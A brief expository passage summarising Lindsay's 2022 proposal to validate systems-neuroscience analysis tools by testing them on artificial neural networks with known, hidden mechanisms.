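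*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) points out that neuroscientists have little empirical evidence that their common analysis tools quickly find what the tools are meant to find, even in brains. Lindsay proposes testing the tools on artificial networks, and Mineault and colleagues likewise think that neuroscience has much to gain from methods developed for AI. In a fair test, researchers would hide a known mechanism in a network, give an analyst only the kind of recordings that can be made in a brain, and check whether the tool leads the analyst to the right place to intervene.
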